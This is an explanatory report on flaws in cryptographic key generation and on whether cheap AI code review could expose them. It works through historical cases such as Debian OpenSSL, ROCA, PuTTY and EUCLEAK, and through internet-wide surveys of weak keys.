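# Will cheap AI code review expose long-hidden flaws in cryptographic software?

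## Why cryptographic code fails silently

Cryptographic software keeps messages private, shows who signed a document or program, and controls who can log in to a server or spend bitcoin. Its methods are mostly public, and its security depends on a secret number, the key, which nobody else should be able to guess. The software therefore has to generate numbers that an attacker cannot predict, and programmers have got this wrong many times. Such a mistake can go unnoticed in released software for years because the resulting keys still look random and work normally.

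Language models can now search source code for such mistakes at low cost. Both maintainers and attackers can use this AI review, so a long-hidden flaw may be quietly fixed or used for theft, depending on which of them finds it first.

### Keys, seeds and nonces

In the simplest form of encryption, two parties share one secret key. In public-key cryptography, each owner has a pair of keys, and publishes one and keeps the other private. Working out the private key from the public one should take more computing power than anyone has.

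Software often derives many keys from one secret starting value, called the seed. The owner of a cryptocurrency wallet writes the seed down as a recovery phrase, a list of ordinary words. Anyone who learns or guesses the seed can compute every key in the wallet and spend the money.

A nonce is a number meant to be used only once, in a single encryption or signature. Some methods depend on nonces more than others. *Randomness Requirements for Security* (Eastlake, Schiller and Crocker, 2005), an internet engineering guideline, compares two ways of signing. Plain RSA, a widely used public-key method, needs random numbers only to make the key pair, while the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), a US government standard, needs good random numbers for every signature. A DSA key that was unpredictable when it was made can therefore leak years later if a signing program picks bad nonces.

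### Entropy and the effective search space

Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a value is to an attacker. A value that is equally likely to be any of 2^n numbers has n bits of entropy, so each extra bit doubles the possibilities. An attacker who tries them one by one will, on average, find the right one after trying half of them.

The length of a key only sets an upper limit on its entropy. Its strength depends on the effective search space, the number of values an attacker would have to try. Eastlake and colleagues gave the extreme example of a program that computes each 128-bit key from an 8-bit seed. The keys look as long as any others, but an attacker who knows the program can run it with every possible seed and get only 256 candidates.

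The table below shows how fast the work grows for an attacker who can test a billion guesses a second.

| Entropy | Number of values | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 256 | a quarter of a microsecond |
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | about 18 minutes |
| 64 bits | about 1.8 × 10^19 | about 585 years |
| 128 bits | about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^22 years |

Guessing is easy to divide among machines. A thousand machines would finish the 64-bit case in about seven months. Even a billion would need about ten trillion years for 128 bits, which is why designers commonly treat 128 bits as a safe target.

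These figures assume that all values are equally likely. When they are not, the attacker starts with the most likely values, and an average measure of unpredictability can mislead. The usual one, Shannon entropy, is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible value. Eastlake and colleagues imagined a faulty generator that returns zero half the time and a random 128-bit number otherwise. Its Shannon entropy is about 64 bits, yet an attacker who tries only zero breaks half the keys. Cryptographers therefore prefer min-entropy, −log₂ of the largest single probability, which is 1 bit for this generator.

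### Hardware and software generators

A hardware random number generator is a circuit that draws unpredictable bits from physical noise. *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025), a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists thermal noise and small timing variations in electronic oscillators among the possible sources. A device without such a circuit has to collect its entropy elsewhere, such as from the system time, the contents of memory or mouse movements. NIST regards these sources as generally less reliable because it is hard to tell how unpredictable a person or a network is. Eastlake and colleagues noted that a clock may advance in much larger steps than its specification suggests, and that outsiders can often work out the patterns in serial numbers.

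A software random number generator stretches a seed into a long run of random-looking output. It uses the seed to set up a secret internal state, then computes some output and a new state at each request. Some designs also take in fresh entropy from time to time. Between those additions the generator is deterministic, so anyone who knows its starting state can reproduce the output exactly. The output never contains more entropy than the generator took in, however long it is.

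This is no defect if the starting value is good. Eastlake and colleagues estimate that a strong software generator needs only a few hundred unpredictable bits, supplied at start-up or once a day. Modern systems usually combine the two types. Hardware noise seeds a software generator, which may seed another inside an application, and the last generator in the chain makes the key. Barker, Kelsey and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Standards on Random Number Generation*, compared NIST's rules with those of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). When software generators seed one another, the German rules require an evaluator to examine the whole tree, because checking one generator and its immediate source cannot guarantee security. For much the same reason, a reviewer who reads only the file that makes the keys cannot be sure that they are secure.

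### The main kinds of implementation flaw

An implementation flaw is a mistake in the code that carries out a cryptographic method. Five kinds recur:

- A weak starting value. The program seeds its generator from something an attacker can guess, such as the clock, so that only a small set of keys can ever come out.
- The wrong generator. The code that makes keys draws on a generator that its developers did not intend for the purpose, as happened in the Coldcard bitcoin wallet according to Coinkite's *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026).
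- A repeated or biased nonce. The program uses a nonce twice, or favours some values over others, and its signatures or encrypted messages gradually give secrets away.
- Badly structured primes. An RSA key pair starts from two large secret prime numbers, and the public key contains their product. If the software picks primes from a narrow or patterned set, or two devices pick the same one, recovering them can become feasible.
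- Faulty verification. The code that checks a signature or a certificate accepts some that it should reject. The keys may be excellent, and an impostor still gets through.

Versions 0.68 to 0.80 of PuTTY, a free program for logging in to remote computers, generated biased nonces when signing with one type of key, NIST P-521. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2024-31497*, a copy of the public record of the flaw, about 60 signatures are enough to expose the private key. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cryptographic Vulnerability in PuTTY* (2024) notes that some developers sign their changes to software in public code repositories, where anyone can read the signatures, so an attacker might not need to break in anywhere to get them. The signatures made with biased nonces were still valid, and any program that checked one would have accepted it.

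### Why ordinary tests miss them

Programmers usually test software by running it and comparing the result with the one they expect. That works badly for a random key, which has no correct value to compare it with. A key drawn from a set small enough to search still has the right length and format. It encrypts messages that the matching key can decrypt, and other companies' products accept it, so nothing crashes and no user complains. Faulty signature verification survives for a related reason, since tests that use only genuine signatures will pass even if the code also accepts forged ones.

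Statistical tests can miss a flawed random number generator because they examine only its output, while an attacker exploits how that output was produced. The best-known set, NIST's SP 800-22, consists of 15 tests, which typically run on a sample of a million bits. They check, for example, whether ones and zeros are about equally common and whether long runs of the same digit turn up too often. Eastlake and colleagues described a generator that encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a standard cipher and a constant key. Its output has excellent statistics, but anyone who knows the key can predict all of it. Conversely, a file of die rolls stored as text has poor statistics but plenty of unpredictability.

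Saarinen (2022), in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, went further and called for NIST to withdraw SP 800-22 as "actively harmful". He wrote that standard cryptographic algorithms pass its tests "even without any secret seeding material". His best evidence came from the document's own appendix, which describes reference generators that pass the tests even though none is fit for modern cryptography. One has an internal state of only 31 bits, which the attacker in the table above could search in about two seconds.

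Specialists largely agree that passing statistical tests does not show that a random number generator is secure. NIST had already warned in the abstract of its test suite that "statistical testing cannot serve as a substitute for cryptanalysis". After a public review, NIST (2022) decided to revise the document and reject its use for assessing cryptographic random number generators. But a developer who sees fifteen tests pass may well not know about this limitation.

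Better checks exist, and each covers one part of the chain. In a known-answer test, the tester feeds a software generator a fixed input and compares the output with a published result. This catches errors in the algorithm, but the test supplies its own starting value, so it cannot detect a weak one in real use. Health tests check the raw noise inside a hardware generator for signs of failure, such as the same value coming up many times in a row. They have to run on the noise before it is processed, because processing can make even a dead source look random. For the same reason, Barker and colleagues wrote in their comparison with the German rules that estimating entropy reliably requires knowing how the noise arises. Statistics on the output alone can only serve as a sanity check.

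Hardware can also fail without reporting an error. AMD disclosed that on its Zen 5 processors, some forms of the instruction that fetches random bits may return zero too often while signalling success. A program that checked the signal would still have used the zeros.

Even a flawless random number generator with working health tests gives no protection if the code that makes the keys takes its numbers from somewhere else. To find that out, someone has to trace the path from the noise source to the finished key, often through several libraries that different groups maintain. This close reading is slow and expensive for people, and it is the part of the job that AI review might make cheap.

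### Why an update does not repair old keys

Installing an update ends the danger from most software flaws on that machine, but it does not repair keys that a flawed key generator has already produced. The new version of the program will go on using the stored key, and it may have no way to tell that the key came from a small search space.

In its PuTTY advisory, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore therefore asked users to install the new version at once. It also asked them to treat every P-521 key they had used with PuTTY as compromised and revoke it, since an attacker who has enough of the old signatures can still work out the private key. The Debian project, which makes a version of the Linux operating system, had similarly asked users to recreate all affected keys "from scratch" after its own flaw, according to the notice *Cryptographic weakness on Debian systems* (2008).

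Replacing such keys and moving whatever they protect to new ones is called migration, and it takes much more effort than a software update. The owner has to hear about the flaw, find out which keys the faulty version made, generate new ones with repaired software, and get every server and correspondent to accept the new key and refuse the old one. If only the owner holds a wallet's keys, the owner must also transfer the money, because the manufacturer cannot. A new key also cannot protect messages encrypted with the weak key that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

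Disclosing a flaw that makes keys guessable is awkward because a vendor can hardly tell owners to replace their keys without alerting attackers. The repaired code may also reveal the flaw to anyone who compares it with the old version.

### Flaws in code and weaknesses in mathematics

An implementation flaw affects the products that contain the faulty code, while a correct program using the same cryptographic method remains safe. A weakness in the method affects every program that uses it, even those without mistakes, and the remedy is to change to another method. The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI of 5 December 2026, published by Anthropic (2026), concerns weaknesses of the second kind, which are "in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". Both kinds may force people to replace keys, but even a thorough code review can only be expected to find mistakes in the code.

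### Four quantities behind the question

Whether cheap AI review of cryptographic code will do more good than harm depends on four quantities, and they need different kinds of evidence.

How much intensive review can achieve depends partly on how many flaws exist. A latent flaw is one in released software that its maintainers do not yet know about. The backlog is the stock of such flaws in software now in use. Nobody can count it directly, but the detection lag of past flaws, the time from first release to public disclosure, gives some idea of how long others might stay hidden. If the backlog is small and new code adds little to it, a period of intensive review could remove most of it. If it is large, finding one more flaw does little to reduce an attacker's choice of targets.

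Defenders gain most when they find the flaws that attackers would have found, and find them first. This depends on rediscovery, where a second party independently finds a flaw that someone already knows about. If rediscovery is rare, a defender could fix many flaws and still miss the one that an attacker is using.

How quickly owners replace keys also matters. A maintainer may fix the code within a day of learning about a flaw, while some of the weak keys stay in use for years.

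Finally, losses can occur before the new keys are in place. Their size depends on what the old keys protect and how easily an attacker can turn a guessed key into money. A thief who guesses the seed of a cryptocurrency wallet can empty it in a single transaction, while a weak login key on a forgotten device may never lead to any loss.

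## Key-generation flaws that researchers found

Six flaws that became public between 1995 and 2024 are unusually well documented. In the Netscape, Debian and Infineon RSA cases, software made keys that an outsider could guess or work out. The GnuPG flaw made a random number generator partly predictable, but may never have endangered a key. In PuTTY and in the Infineon chips vulnerable to the EUCLEAK attack, well-made keys could leak when used for signing.

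### Netscape's predictable seed

In 1995 Netscape made the leading web browser, which encrypted credit card numbers on their way to online shops. The browser made a new key for each session, but it seeded its random number generator with values an outsider could largely guess, such as the time of day. Karlton (1996), writing from Netscape in *Mousepad RNG's*, traced the problem to the seed and said that someone running programs on the same machine had the best chance of exploiting it. Even 128-bit session keys had at most about 47 bits of entropy, so an attacker testing a billion guesses a second could try every possibility in about 39 hours.

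Ian Goldberg, a doctoral student at Berkeley, looked into the generator after someone suggested it on a mailing list. Netscape kept its source code private, so he examined the compiled program with a debugger, a tool for following a program step by step as it runs. He posted his first results in *Netscape's RNG* on 29 August 1995, less than a year after Netscape released its first browser. Goldberg and Wagner later described the work for programmers in *Randomness and the Netscape Browser*.

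Netscape's own staff could have found the flaw by reading the code. Jeff Weinstein, who had taken over the company's security library, admitted that the seed code "was not an area that I thought to examine" (quoted in May, 1995, *netscape's response*). The company then asked outside experts to help check the repair (ElGamal, 1995, *Random seed*). Because session keys were short-lived, users who installed the new version had no old keys to replace.

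### Debian's OpenSSL package

OpenSSL is a library of cryptographic functions that many programs share, and Debian distributes its own adapted version. In 2006 a Debian developer removed code that fed unpredictable data into the library's random number generator, because a tool for finding programming errors had flagged it. After that, almost the only input that varied was the number the operating system assigns to each running program, so a given kind of computer could generate only about 32,768 different keys of each type and length, or 15 bits of entropy.

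Weimer (2008) dated the first faulty version of Debian's OpenSSL package to 17 September 2006 in the Debian security advisory of 13 May 2008, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*. Over those 20 months, the flaw spread from Debian's development branch to its stable release. The weak keys included those for remote logins, private networks and website certificates. Keys made with GnuPG and GNUTLS were unaffected because those programs did not use OpenSSL's random number generator.

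The flaw also endangered DSA keys that the faulty software had not made. Bad nonces can expose a sound DSA key, so Weimer told users to treat any DSA key as compromised if they had ever signed with it on an affected system. Computers that did not run Debian were at risk if someone had copied a weak key onto them. Nobody could count all these keys, and some stayed in use for years.

Weimer credited Luciano Bello with the discovery but didn't describe how Bello made it. Debian's change had introduced the flaw into its own version of OpenSSL. Anyone could have read that code during those 20 months, but even a perfect audit of the original OpenSSL would have missed the flaw.

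Someone could also have noticed the flaw by collecting one key of the same type from each of about 213 similar machines. If the program numbers were evenly spread, there would have been an even chance that at least two of those keys were identical, which should never happen with sound 2048-bit keys.

### The GnuPG and Libgcrypt generator

GnuPG is a free program for encrypting and signing email and files, and Libgcrypt is the library that grew out of it. On 17 August 2016, Koch (2016) announced a flaw in the random number generator used by both in *Security fixes for Libgcrypt and GnuPG 1.4*. Anyone who obtained 4,640 bits of the generator's output could predict the next 160. The mistake was in the function that mixes the generator's stored entropy, and had been in every version on every platform since 1998.

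The flaw lasted 18 years in security software but seems to have done little harm. Koch reported that a first analysis found existing RSA keys were not weakened. An attacker would rarely see that much consecutive raw output, since programs turn most of it into secrets.

Felix Dörre and Vladimir Klebanov of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology found the flaw while developing software that analyses a random number generator's source code for places where entropy gets lost. Gutmann (2016), replying to Koch's announcement, pointed out that neither his own earlier survey of generators nor another well-known one had covered GnuPG's.

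Gutmann's exchange with the developers became an informal test of whether someone reading the code could have found the flaw. He had written the paper that the GnuPG generator was modelled on. Koch had announced that the flaw was in the mixing function but gave no details. Gutmann downloaded an old copy of the source code and, 25 minutes after asking for more information, posted an explanation of what was wrong. Later that afternoon he compared it with the researchers' paper and found that he had identified the same problem, with one detail in the wrong place.

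Gutmann was able to see the flaw in the code within half an hour, but he knew which function to read and what the mistake allowed an attacker to do, and few people understood the design better. A reviewer who has to check a whole library without those hints has a much harder task. The code also had no comments, so even Gutmann could not tell whether its departure from his design was deliberate.

### Infineon's RSA keys

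Infineon is one of the three largest makers of secure chips, which go into identity cards, laptops and login devices. Its chips drew good random numbers, but its software library built large primes to a fixed pattern, probably because finding them is slow on a small chip. As a result, each 256-bit prime in a 512-bit RSA key had only 99 bits of entropy, according to *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Nemec, Sys and colleagues. The flaw is known as ROCA, after the paper's title.

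The researchers estimated that breaking a key on rented computers in 2017 would cost at most $76 for a 1024-bit key and about $40,000 for a 2048-bit key, the most common length at the time. Keys of 3072 and 4096 bits were impractical to break. A 3072-bit key was harder to break than a 4096-bit one because the pattern varied with key length.

The researchers, most of them at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, came across this flaw through an earlier project, in which they compared large numbers of keys from different products to see whether they could tell from a key which software made it. Infineon's keys stood out because dividing them by small primes gave some remainders unusually often. The team had neither the source code nor the compiled library, which the chips keep in protected memory, so they worked out the pattern from the keys alone.

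That worked because the pattern carries over into the public key. A program can recognise an affected public key in microseconds, and the team's test produced no false positives on a million keys from OpenSSL. A weak seed usually leaves no such pattern in a single key.

Nemec and colleagues traced the faulty code to 2012 or earlier. They told Infineon about it in early February 2017 and disclosed it publicly in mid-October. They estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. Ten of the 41 laptop models they examined had a security chip that produced weak keys.

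Their best figures came from Estonia, where the government publishes the public keys of the identity cards that citizens use to sign documents and vote online. In a random sample of 130,152 citizens, 71,417 (55%) had vulnerable keys, as did all 4,414 sampled e-residents (foreigners who hold an Estonian digital identity). Keys for the separate mobile phone service were not vulnerable. Other countries did not publish their keys, and the researchers could examine only a few cards from three of them. They found vulnerable keys in Slovak cards but could not tell how many others had them.

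Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu had released updates and guidance by the time of the disclosure, according to *Public disclosure*, the notice from the research group CRoCS. Many cards could not be updated because the library was in read-only memory. Their owners could still import a key generated by other software or choose a key length that the attack did not affect.

The affected products had passed demanding evaluations under FIPS 140-2, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, and Common Criteria, an international scheme in which accredited laboratories examine a product in depth. Nemec and colleagues argued that Common Criteria encourages secrecy because it gives products points for designs that attackers would find hard to obtain. They wrote that secrecy may keep some attackers from finding a flaw, but it also delays the flaw's discovery, so more faulty devices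 reach users.

The researchers noticed that Infineon's method resembled a published algorithm by Joye and Paillier, but used a constant where the published algorithm picks a random value. The published algorithm does not have the flaw. A reviewer with the source code could have compared the two and asked why Infineon had made the change, though working out how much it mattered would still have taken some mathematics.

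### PuTTY's biased nonces

LRQA's *Flaw in PuTTY P-521 ECDSA signature generation leaks SSH private keys* dates the signing code to September 2001, when programs on Windows had no dependable source of random numbers. As a sensible precaution, PuTTY computed each nonce from the private key and the message, using a hash function (which turns any input into a scrambled number of fixed length) with a 512-bit result. This was ample for DSA, whose nonces then had 160 bits. Years later the developers reused the code for the NIST P-521 curve, which needs 521-bit nonces, so the first nine bits of every nonce were zero.

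PuTTY's developers list version 0.68, released in February 2017, as the first with the flaw. Bäumer (2024) announced it about seven years later, on 15 April 2024, in *Secret Key Recovery of NIST P-521 Private Keys Through Biased ECDSA Nonces*. FileZilla, WinSCP, TortoiseGit and TortoiseSVN, which people use to transfer files or manage source code, also included the faulty code. Nobody knows how many keys were exposed, because these programs run on users' own computers and internet scans can only count servers.

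Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues found the PuTTY flaw by testing 24 programs that log in to remote computers (*On the Security of SSH Client Signatures*, 2025). They connected each program to their own server and had it sign the same data more than once, which reveals whether the program draws its nonces at random or computes them. PuTTY computed them with its own scheme, which matched no standard, and with P-521 the nonces were heavily biased.

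Cryptographers had recommended computed nonces as protection against bad random numbers. Bäumer and colleagues were the first to show that computed nonces can also expose a key if the formula is wrong. A review that checked only whether PuTTY relied on weak random numbers would have missed the flaw.

PuTTY's source code was public throughout, and the flaw was visible in it as a mismatch between two sizes. To notice it, a reader had to follow the old DSA code into its new use. PuTTY's developers had rewritten most of their cryptographic code by version 0.77, but their aim was to stop secrets leaking through differences in timing and memory use, and the flaw remained.

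### Infineon's EUCLEAK side channel

A side channel is a physical trace of a computation, such as its duration or the radio waves that a chip gives off. Roche (2024) showed in *EUCLEAK* that Infineon's library leaked information about the nonce through a side channel when signing with ECDSA, the elliptic-curve version of DSA. One step took longer for some nonces than for others. The library first disguised the nonce with a random mask, but the mask was too short to protect it.

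An attacker needs physical access to the device for a few minutes, expensive equipment and considerable skill. Roche carried out the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device that people plug in to prove their identity when they log in. Yubico, its maker, confirmed that the whole YubiKey 5 series was vulnerable up to firmware 5.7. Its advisory also covered three other product lines, according to Biometric Update's *Side-channel vulnerability found in legacy Yubikey firmware*. Roche suspected that every Infineon security chip running the company's own library had the flaw, but Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this. NinjaLab, Roche's company, advised people to keep using their YubiKeys because phishing is a far more likely danger than theft by someone equipped for this attack.

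The discovery took more than two years, with long breaks. YubiKeys do not let outsiders run their own programs, so Roche bought a programmable smart card with a similar chip and measured its electromagnetic emissions as it signed. His first attack, in 2023, failed, and he considered the project "definitely closed" that summer. He took it up again in early 2024, broke the smart card in March and the YubiKey in April, and told the manufacturers two weeks later. The report came out on 3 September. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes work at NCC Group, another security company, to reproduce the result.

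Roche estimates that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at demanding levels. His list has 77 certification reports from 2010 to 2024. Many were for repeat evaluations of the same chips, and one chip received seven certificates, so these were not 77 independent searches. Still, the evaluators were specialists whose job included looking for side channels.

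It is not entirely clear whether the evaluation laboratories had the source code. Roche wrote that such laboratories have access to it, but Nemec and colleagues had written earlier that Infineon's RSA library came only in compiled form, "even for certification". The statements concern different parts of Infineon's software, and the practice may also have changed between the two.

Reading the source would have shown that the step took a variable amount of time, but also that Infineon had added a mask to protect it. Nobody had published a side-channel attack on this algorithm, and Roche quoted a 2020 paper that described it as safe for that reason. An evaluator could have read the code correctly and still judged it acceptable, because showing that it was unsafe took measurements and a new method of attack.

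### How the routes to discovery compare

| Flaw | How the finders got there | Who could read the source | Would reading it have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netscape | Reverse engineering of the compiled program | Netscape | Yes |
| Debian OpenSSL | Not described in the advisory | Anyone | Yes, in Debian's own version |
| GnuPG and Libgcrypt | Analysis of source code | Anyone | Yes, for an expert |
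| ROCA | Statistics on generated keys | Infineon, possibly evaluators | Probably, with some mathematics |
| PuTTY | Laboratory tests of 24 programs | Anyone | Yes, by comparing two sizes |
| EUCLEAK | Electromagnetic measurements | Infineon and, according to Roche, evaluators | Only to raise a suspicion |

In five of the six cases, a competent reader of the right code could probably have found the flaw. Yet GnuPG is the only case in which the finders are known to have worked from source code. Netscape, Infineon and Yubico had not made their code public, so researchers had to use other methods. PuTTY's code was public, but researchers still found its flaw by testing the software from outside.

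Publishing the source therefore did not ensure that anyone checked it. The GnuPG flaw lasted the longest of the six, although anyone could download the code. Few people who knew what to look for seem to have looked. Weinstein had not thought of the seed code, the surveys had left out GnuPG, and PuTTY's developers were busy with a different kind of leak. This is the most hopeful evidence here for AI review, because a model can read every file, including the ones nobody thought to examine.

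Comparing many products also helped the researchers a lot. Infineon's keys looked odd next to keys from other libraries, and PuTTY was one of 24 programs put through the same test. Chance played some part too, most clearly in ROCA, which grew out of research on a different question. A reviewer who studies one program at a time lacks these comparisons and needs something else to compare the program with, such as a published algorithm or a standard.

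Access would limit AI review much as it limited human reviewers. Outsiders could have used AI to review Debian, GnuPG and PuTTY, but only Infineon and perhaps its evaluators could have used it on Infineon's library. A model that can analyse compiled programs might, however, have repeated Goldberg's work on Netscape. For EUCLEAK, a model might have flagged the variable timing, but someone would still have had to measure a chip to learn whether it mattered.

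### Flaws missing from the record

All six flaws are known because someone found them and chose to publish. Criminals and intelligence agencies have good reason to keep quiet about the flaws they find, and a company may fix its own mistake without announcing it. This sample also excludes flaws that nobody has found, so it cannot show what share of all such flaws researchers catch or how long the rest will last.

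These cases also overrepresent flaws that can be detected from outside. Researchers could study Infineon's chips because the weak primes left a pattern in the public keys and the signing step gave off a measurable signal. A closed product with a weak seed may produce neither. If it has too many possible keys for duplicates to turn up by chance, but few enough for a determined attacker to search, outsiders might not notice the flaw until someone exploited it.

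## What scans of keys and devices in use have shown

Most servers send their public key to anyone who connects, so researchers can collect millions of keys within days without the source code or the owners' help. A single key from a faulty random number generator usually looks normal, but comparing it with many others can expose the fault.

### Traces of a faulty generator

The clearest sign of a flaw is a repeated key. Two devices with unrelated owners should never have the same key. If they do, either the manufacturer installed that key on both at the factory or both devices picked their keys from a small set of possible ones.

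Two different RSA public keys can also share a prime. Each public key contains the product of two primes. Recovering well-chosen primes from one product is infeasible, but a computer needs only microseconds to find a prime that two products share. If two devices happen to pick the same prime, anyone with both public keys can therefore break both.

Once researchers understand a flaw, such as Debian's, they can list the keys that the faulty software could produce and check whether anyone uses them. Some generators, including Infineon's, leave a pattern in each key.

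### The surveys of 2012

Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues scanned the whole public internet for *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (2012). They collected 5.8 million distinct certificates (files that link a public key to a name) from 12.8 million hosts using TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. They also collected 6.2 million keys from 10.2 million hosts that accept remote logins over SSH.

Together with an older collection, this made 11 million different RSA keys. Testing every pair separately for a shared prime factor would have taken about 30 years, but a faster algorithm checked them all in 1.3 hours on a rented machine for about $5, a price an attacker could also have paid.

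| Problem | TLS hosts | SSH hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Key repeated on other hosts, apparently unsafely | 714,243 (5.57%) | 981,166 (9.60%) |
| RSA key exposed by a shared prime | 64,081 (0.50%) | 2,459 (0.03%) |
| DSA key exposed by repeated nonces | not tested | 105,728 (1.03%) |

The top row mostly reflects factory-default keys that owners had never changed. These were on 5.23% of TLS hosts, while only 0.34% seemed to have repeated keys because of a bad generator. For SSH, the researchers could not separate the two causes. They had already excluded harmless repeats, such as a hosting company using one key on many addresses.

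Nearly all the weak keys came from routers, firewalls, server management cards and similar devices, made by 55 manufacturers. Only two of the TLS certificates exposed by shared primes came from an authority that browsers trust, and both had expired. The researchers saw no reason to doubt most keys that people generate on ordinary PCs.

Such devices tend to make their keys when they first start, before they have gathered much entropy. Heninger and colleagues modified a Linux computer to imitate a simple device without a working clock and started it 1,000 times. At the point in startup when the SSH program would normally get its seed, the system's random number generator gave predictable, repeatable output.

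This also explains how two devices can share only one prime. They start in the same state and choose the same first prime. If the clock moves to the next second while they look for the other prime, the OpenSSL library mixes in the new time. Because the devices run at slightly different speeds, this happens at different points in their searches, and they choose different primes. The weakness came from how the operating system, the library and the start-up sequence worked together, so a reviewer who read only the library could easily have missed it.

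*Public Keys*, published the same year by Lenstra, Hughes and colleagues, relied mainly on existing collections of keys and avoided intrusive scanning. Its 11.7 million keys included 6.4 million different RSA moduli (products of two primes), of which 12,934 (0.2%) offered no security because they shared a prime with another modulus. One prime appeared in 4,627 of them.

They also found nine primes whose 36 pairwise products were all in use, and called this cluster "the most intriguing – or suspicious". Heninger's group found the same structure and traced it to IBM remote management cards, whose software could choose from only nine primes.

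The teams disagreed about how much this mattered. Lenstra and colleagues counted 5,250 unexpired certificates with exposed 1024-bit keys and thought their data were more worrying than other reports suggested. They would not say which users or devices were affected, so that judgement is hard to check. Heninger's group attributed 99% of the hosts with shared primes to 41 manufacturers, which is good evidence that the problem was mostly in devices.

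### Findings since then

*Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices* (Hastings, Fried and Heninger, 2016) combined nearly six years of internet scans. The researchers broke 313,330 of the 81 million different RSA keys in those scans. In April 2016, 59,628 web-facing hosts still used keys that had been broken, almost as many as in 2011. Because the total number of hosts had tripled, their share had fallen from 0.50% to 0.16%.

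Linux developers fixed their random number generator in July 2012, but manufacturers kept releasing products with the old flaw. The first vulnerable Huawei devices appeared in the scans in April 2015, and the number of vulnerable D-Link devices grew sharply after 2012. The researchers could not determine why, but recommended that manufacturers use current versions of operating systems and libraries.

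Later figures seem to conflict. In 2019 the company Keyfactor examined 75 million certificates and found that 1 in 172 had a key vulnerable to such attacks, according to *A Comprehensive Framework for Building Highly Secure, Network-Connected Devices* (2025). Bitsight's *The Impact of Flawed Pseudorandom Number Generators in Network Devices* reports a steep decline in keys with a shared prime, from more than 20,000 in a random sample of 10 million RSA keys for 2015 to just over 1,200 in a sample of the same size for 2021.

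Sample size may explain part of the difference. A weak key can be detected only if the collection also contains another key that shares one of its primes, so larger collections tend to expose a higher percentage. Bitsight's samples were all the same size, which makes its trend more informative than a comparison between the two companies. Most of the remaining devices were models that earlier studies had already reported.

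In 2023, *Passive SSH Key Compromise via Lattices*, by Ryan, He and colleagues, examined signatures that servers had computed wrongly because of a chance error. Specialists had believed that a passive observer could not exploit such errors in SSH, but the paper showed that a faulty RSA signature could reveal the server's private key.

Researchers examined 3.2 billion signatures, about a billion of them RSA, according to Schneier on Security's *New SSH Vulnerability*. About one RSA signature in a million exposed a key, and the researchers recovered 189 keys. The affected devices came from Cisco, Zyxel, Hillstone Networks and Mocana. The exposed keys may have been perfectly random. A program can prevent the leak by checking each signature before sending it.

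Scans of servers miss the keys people use to log in. Bäumer and colleagues collected 31.6 million public keys that programmers had posted on GitHub, GitLab and Launchpad. In January 2025 they found 98 keys short enough to break, 139 generated with weak randomness and 149 with shared or small factors. These are a tiny share of the total, but one programmer's key may give access to software that many people use.

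GitHub, GitLab and Launchpad all let users upload some kinds of weak key. GitLab planned to add a warning. GitHub closed the researchers' report as out of scope because its policy makes users responsible for their own content. Canonical, which runs Launchpad, stopped replying about the keys after its first response.

Hanno Böck's free tool badkeys tests public keys for known flaws. NLnet funded work from 2024 to 2026 to add more known weak keys and regular monitoring (NLnet, *badkeys*). Böck's *The Debian OpenSSL bug and other Public Private Keys* (2024) describes printers that were found in 2022 to have keys that could be broken with a factoring method more than 300 years old. Lenstra's team had tried the same method on its whole collection of keys in 2012 and found no cases, so a clean result for one year's keys is little evidence that later products are safe.

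Böck and the security company Trail of Bits also found a previously unreported flaw by searching his collection for RSA keys with unusually many zeros. *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes how they recovered 603 RSA and 74 DSA private keys made by CompleteFTP, a file-transfer program. The program's faulty code filled only part of each block of a number with random bits. It made weak RSA keys from December 2016 to March 2019 and weak DSA keys until December 2023.

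The team identified the product from the keys, but finding the cause took longer. The current version generated sound RSA keys because the developer had switched to standard library functions, apparently without knowing about the flaw. The team had to convert the program back into readable code to find the faulty function, which was still there but unused. In an older version, the team found that DSA keys had the same problem.

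Another 26 RSA keys had a similar pattern that remains unexplained. The pattern appears in expired certificates issued to Yahoo, Verizon and other large organisations, and on some devices running NetApp software. The researchers asked the companies which product might have made the keys but got no answer.

### How quickly owners replace weak keys

Debian's flaw gave researchers a rare chance to measure how servers replaced weak keys, because they could tell from outside whether a server still had one. For *When Private Keys are Public* (2009), Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues checked more than 50,000 web servers almost daily, starting four days after the announcement. They drew their list from network traffic at a large university, so it consisted of servers that people used.

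Researchers found weak keys on 751 servers. Almost six months later, 507 had sound keys, 206 still had weak ones and 38 had stopped responding. Some servers shared certificates, and when the researchers counted each certificate once, about half were still unrepaired.

Owners replaced Debian's weak keys much more slowly than they usually install updates for serious flaws. Yilek's group compared the replacements with an earlier study of an OpenSSL flaw, in which nearly all the repairs came in bursts of about two weeks. The weak keys disappeared gradually over the whole six months of the group's study. One likely reason is that certificates expire after a year or two, so some owners renewed them whether or not they had heard about the flaw.

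In 34 cases, a server got a new certificate that still contained a weak key, and in 24 of those the key was the same as before. Certificate authorities could have refused these requests because lists of the weak keys existed, but Yilek and colleagues concluded that the authorities either did not always check or missed some keys.

Later scans kept finding Debian's weak keys. Heninger (2017), in *Random number generation done wrong*, cites 31,111 SSH servers with these keys in 2013. Böck (2024), in *16 years of CVE-2008-0166*, checked the keys that organisations use to sign outgoing email and found 855 weak ones, including some on Cisco and Oracle domains.

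| Date | Keys examined | Weak Debian keys | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Web servers in regular use | 751 (about 1.5%) | Yilek and colleagues |
| 2011 | All reachable TLS hosts | 4,147 (0.03%) | Heninger and colleagues |
| 2012 | All reachable SSH hosts | 53,141 (0.52%) | Heninger and colleagues |
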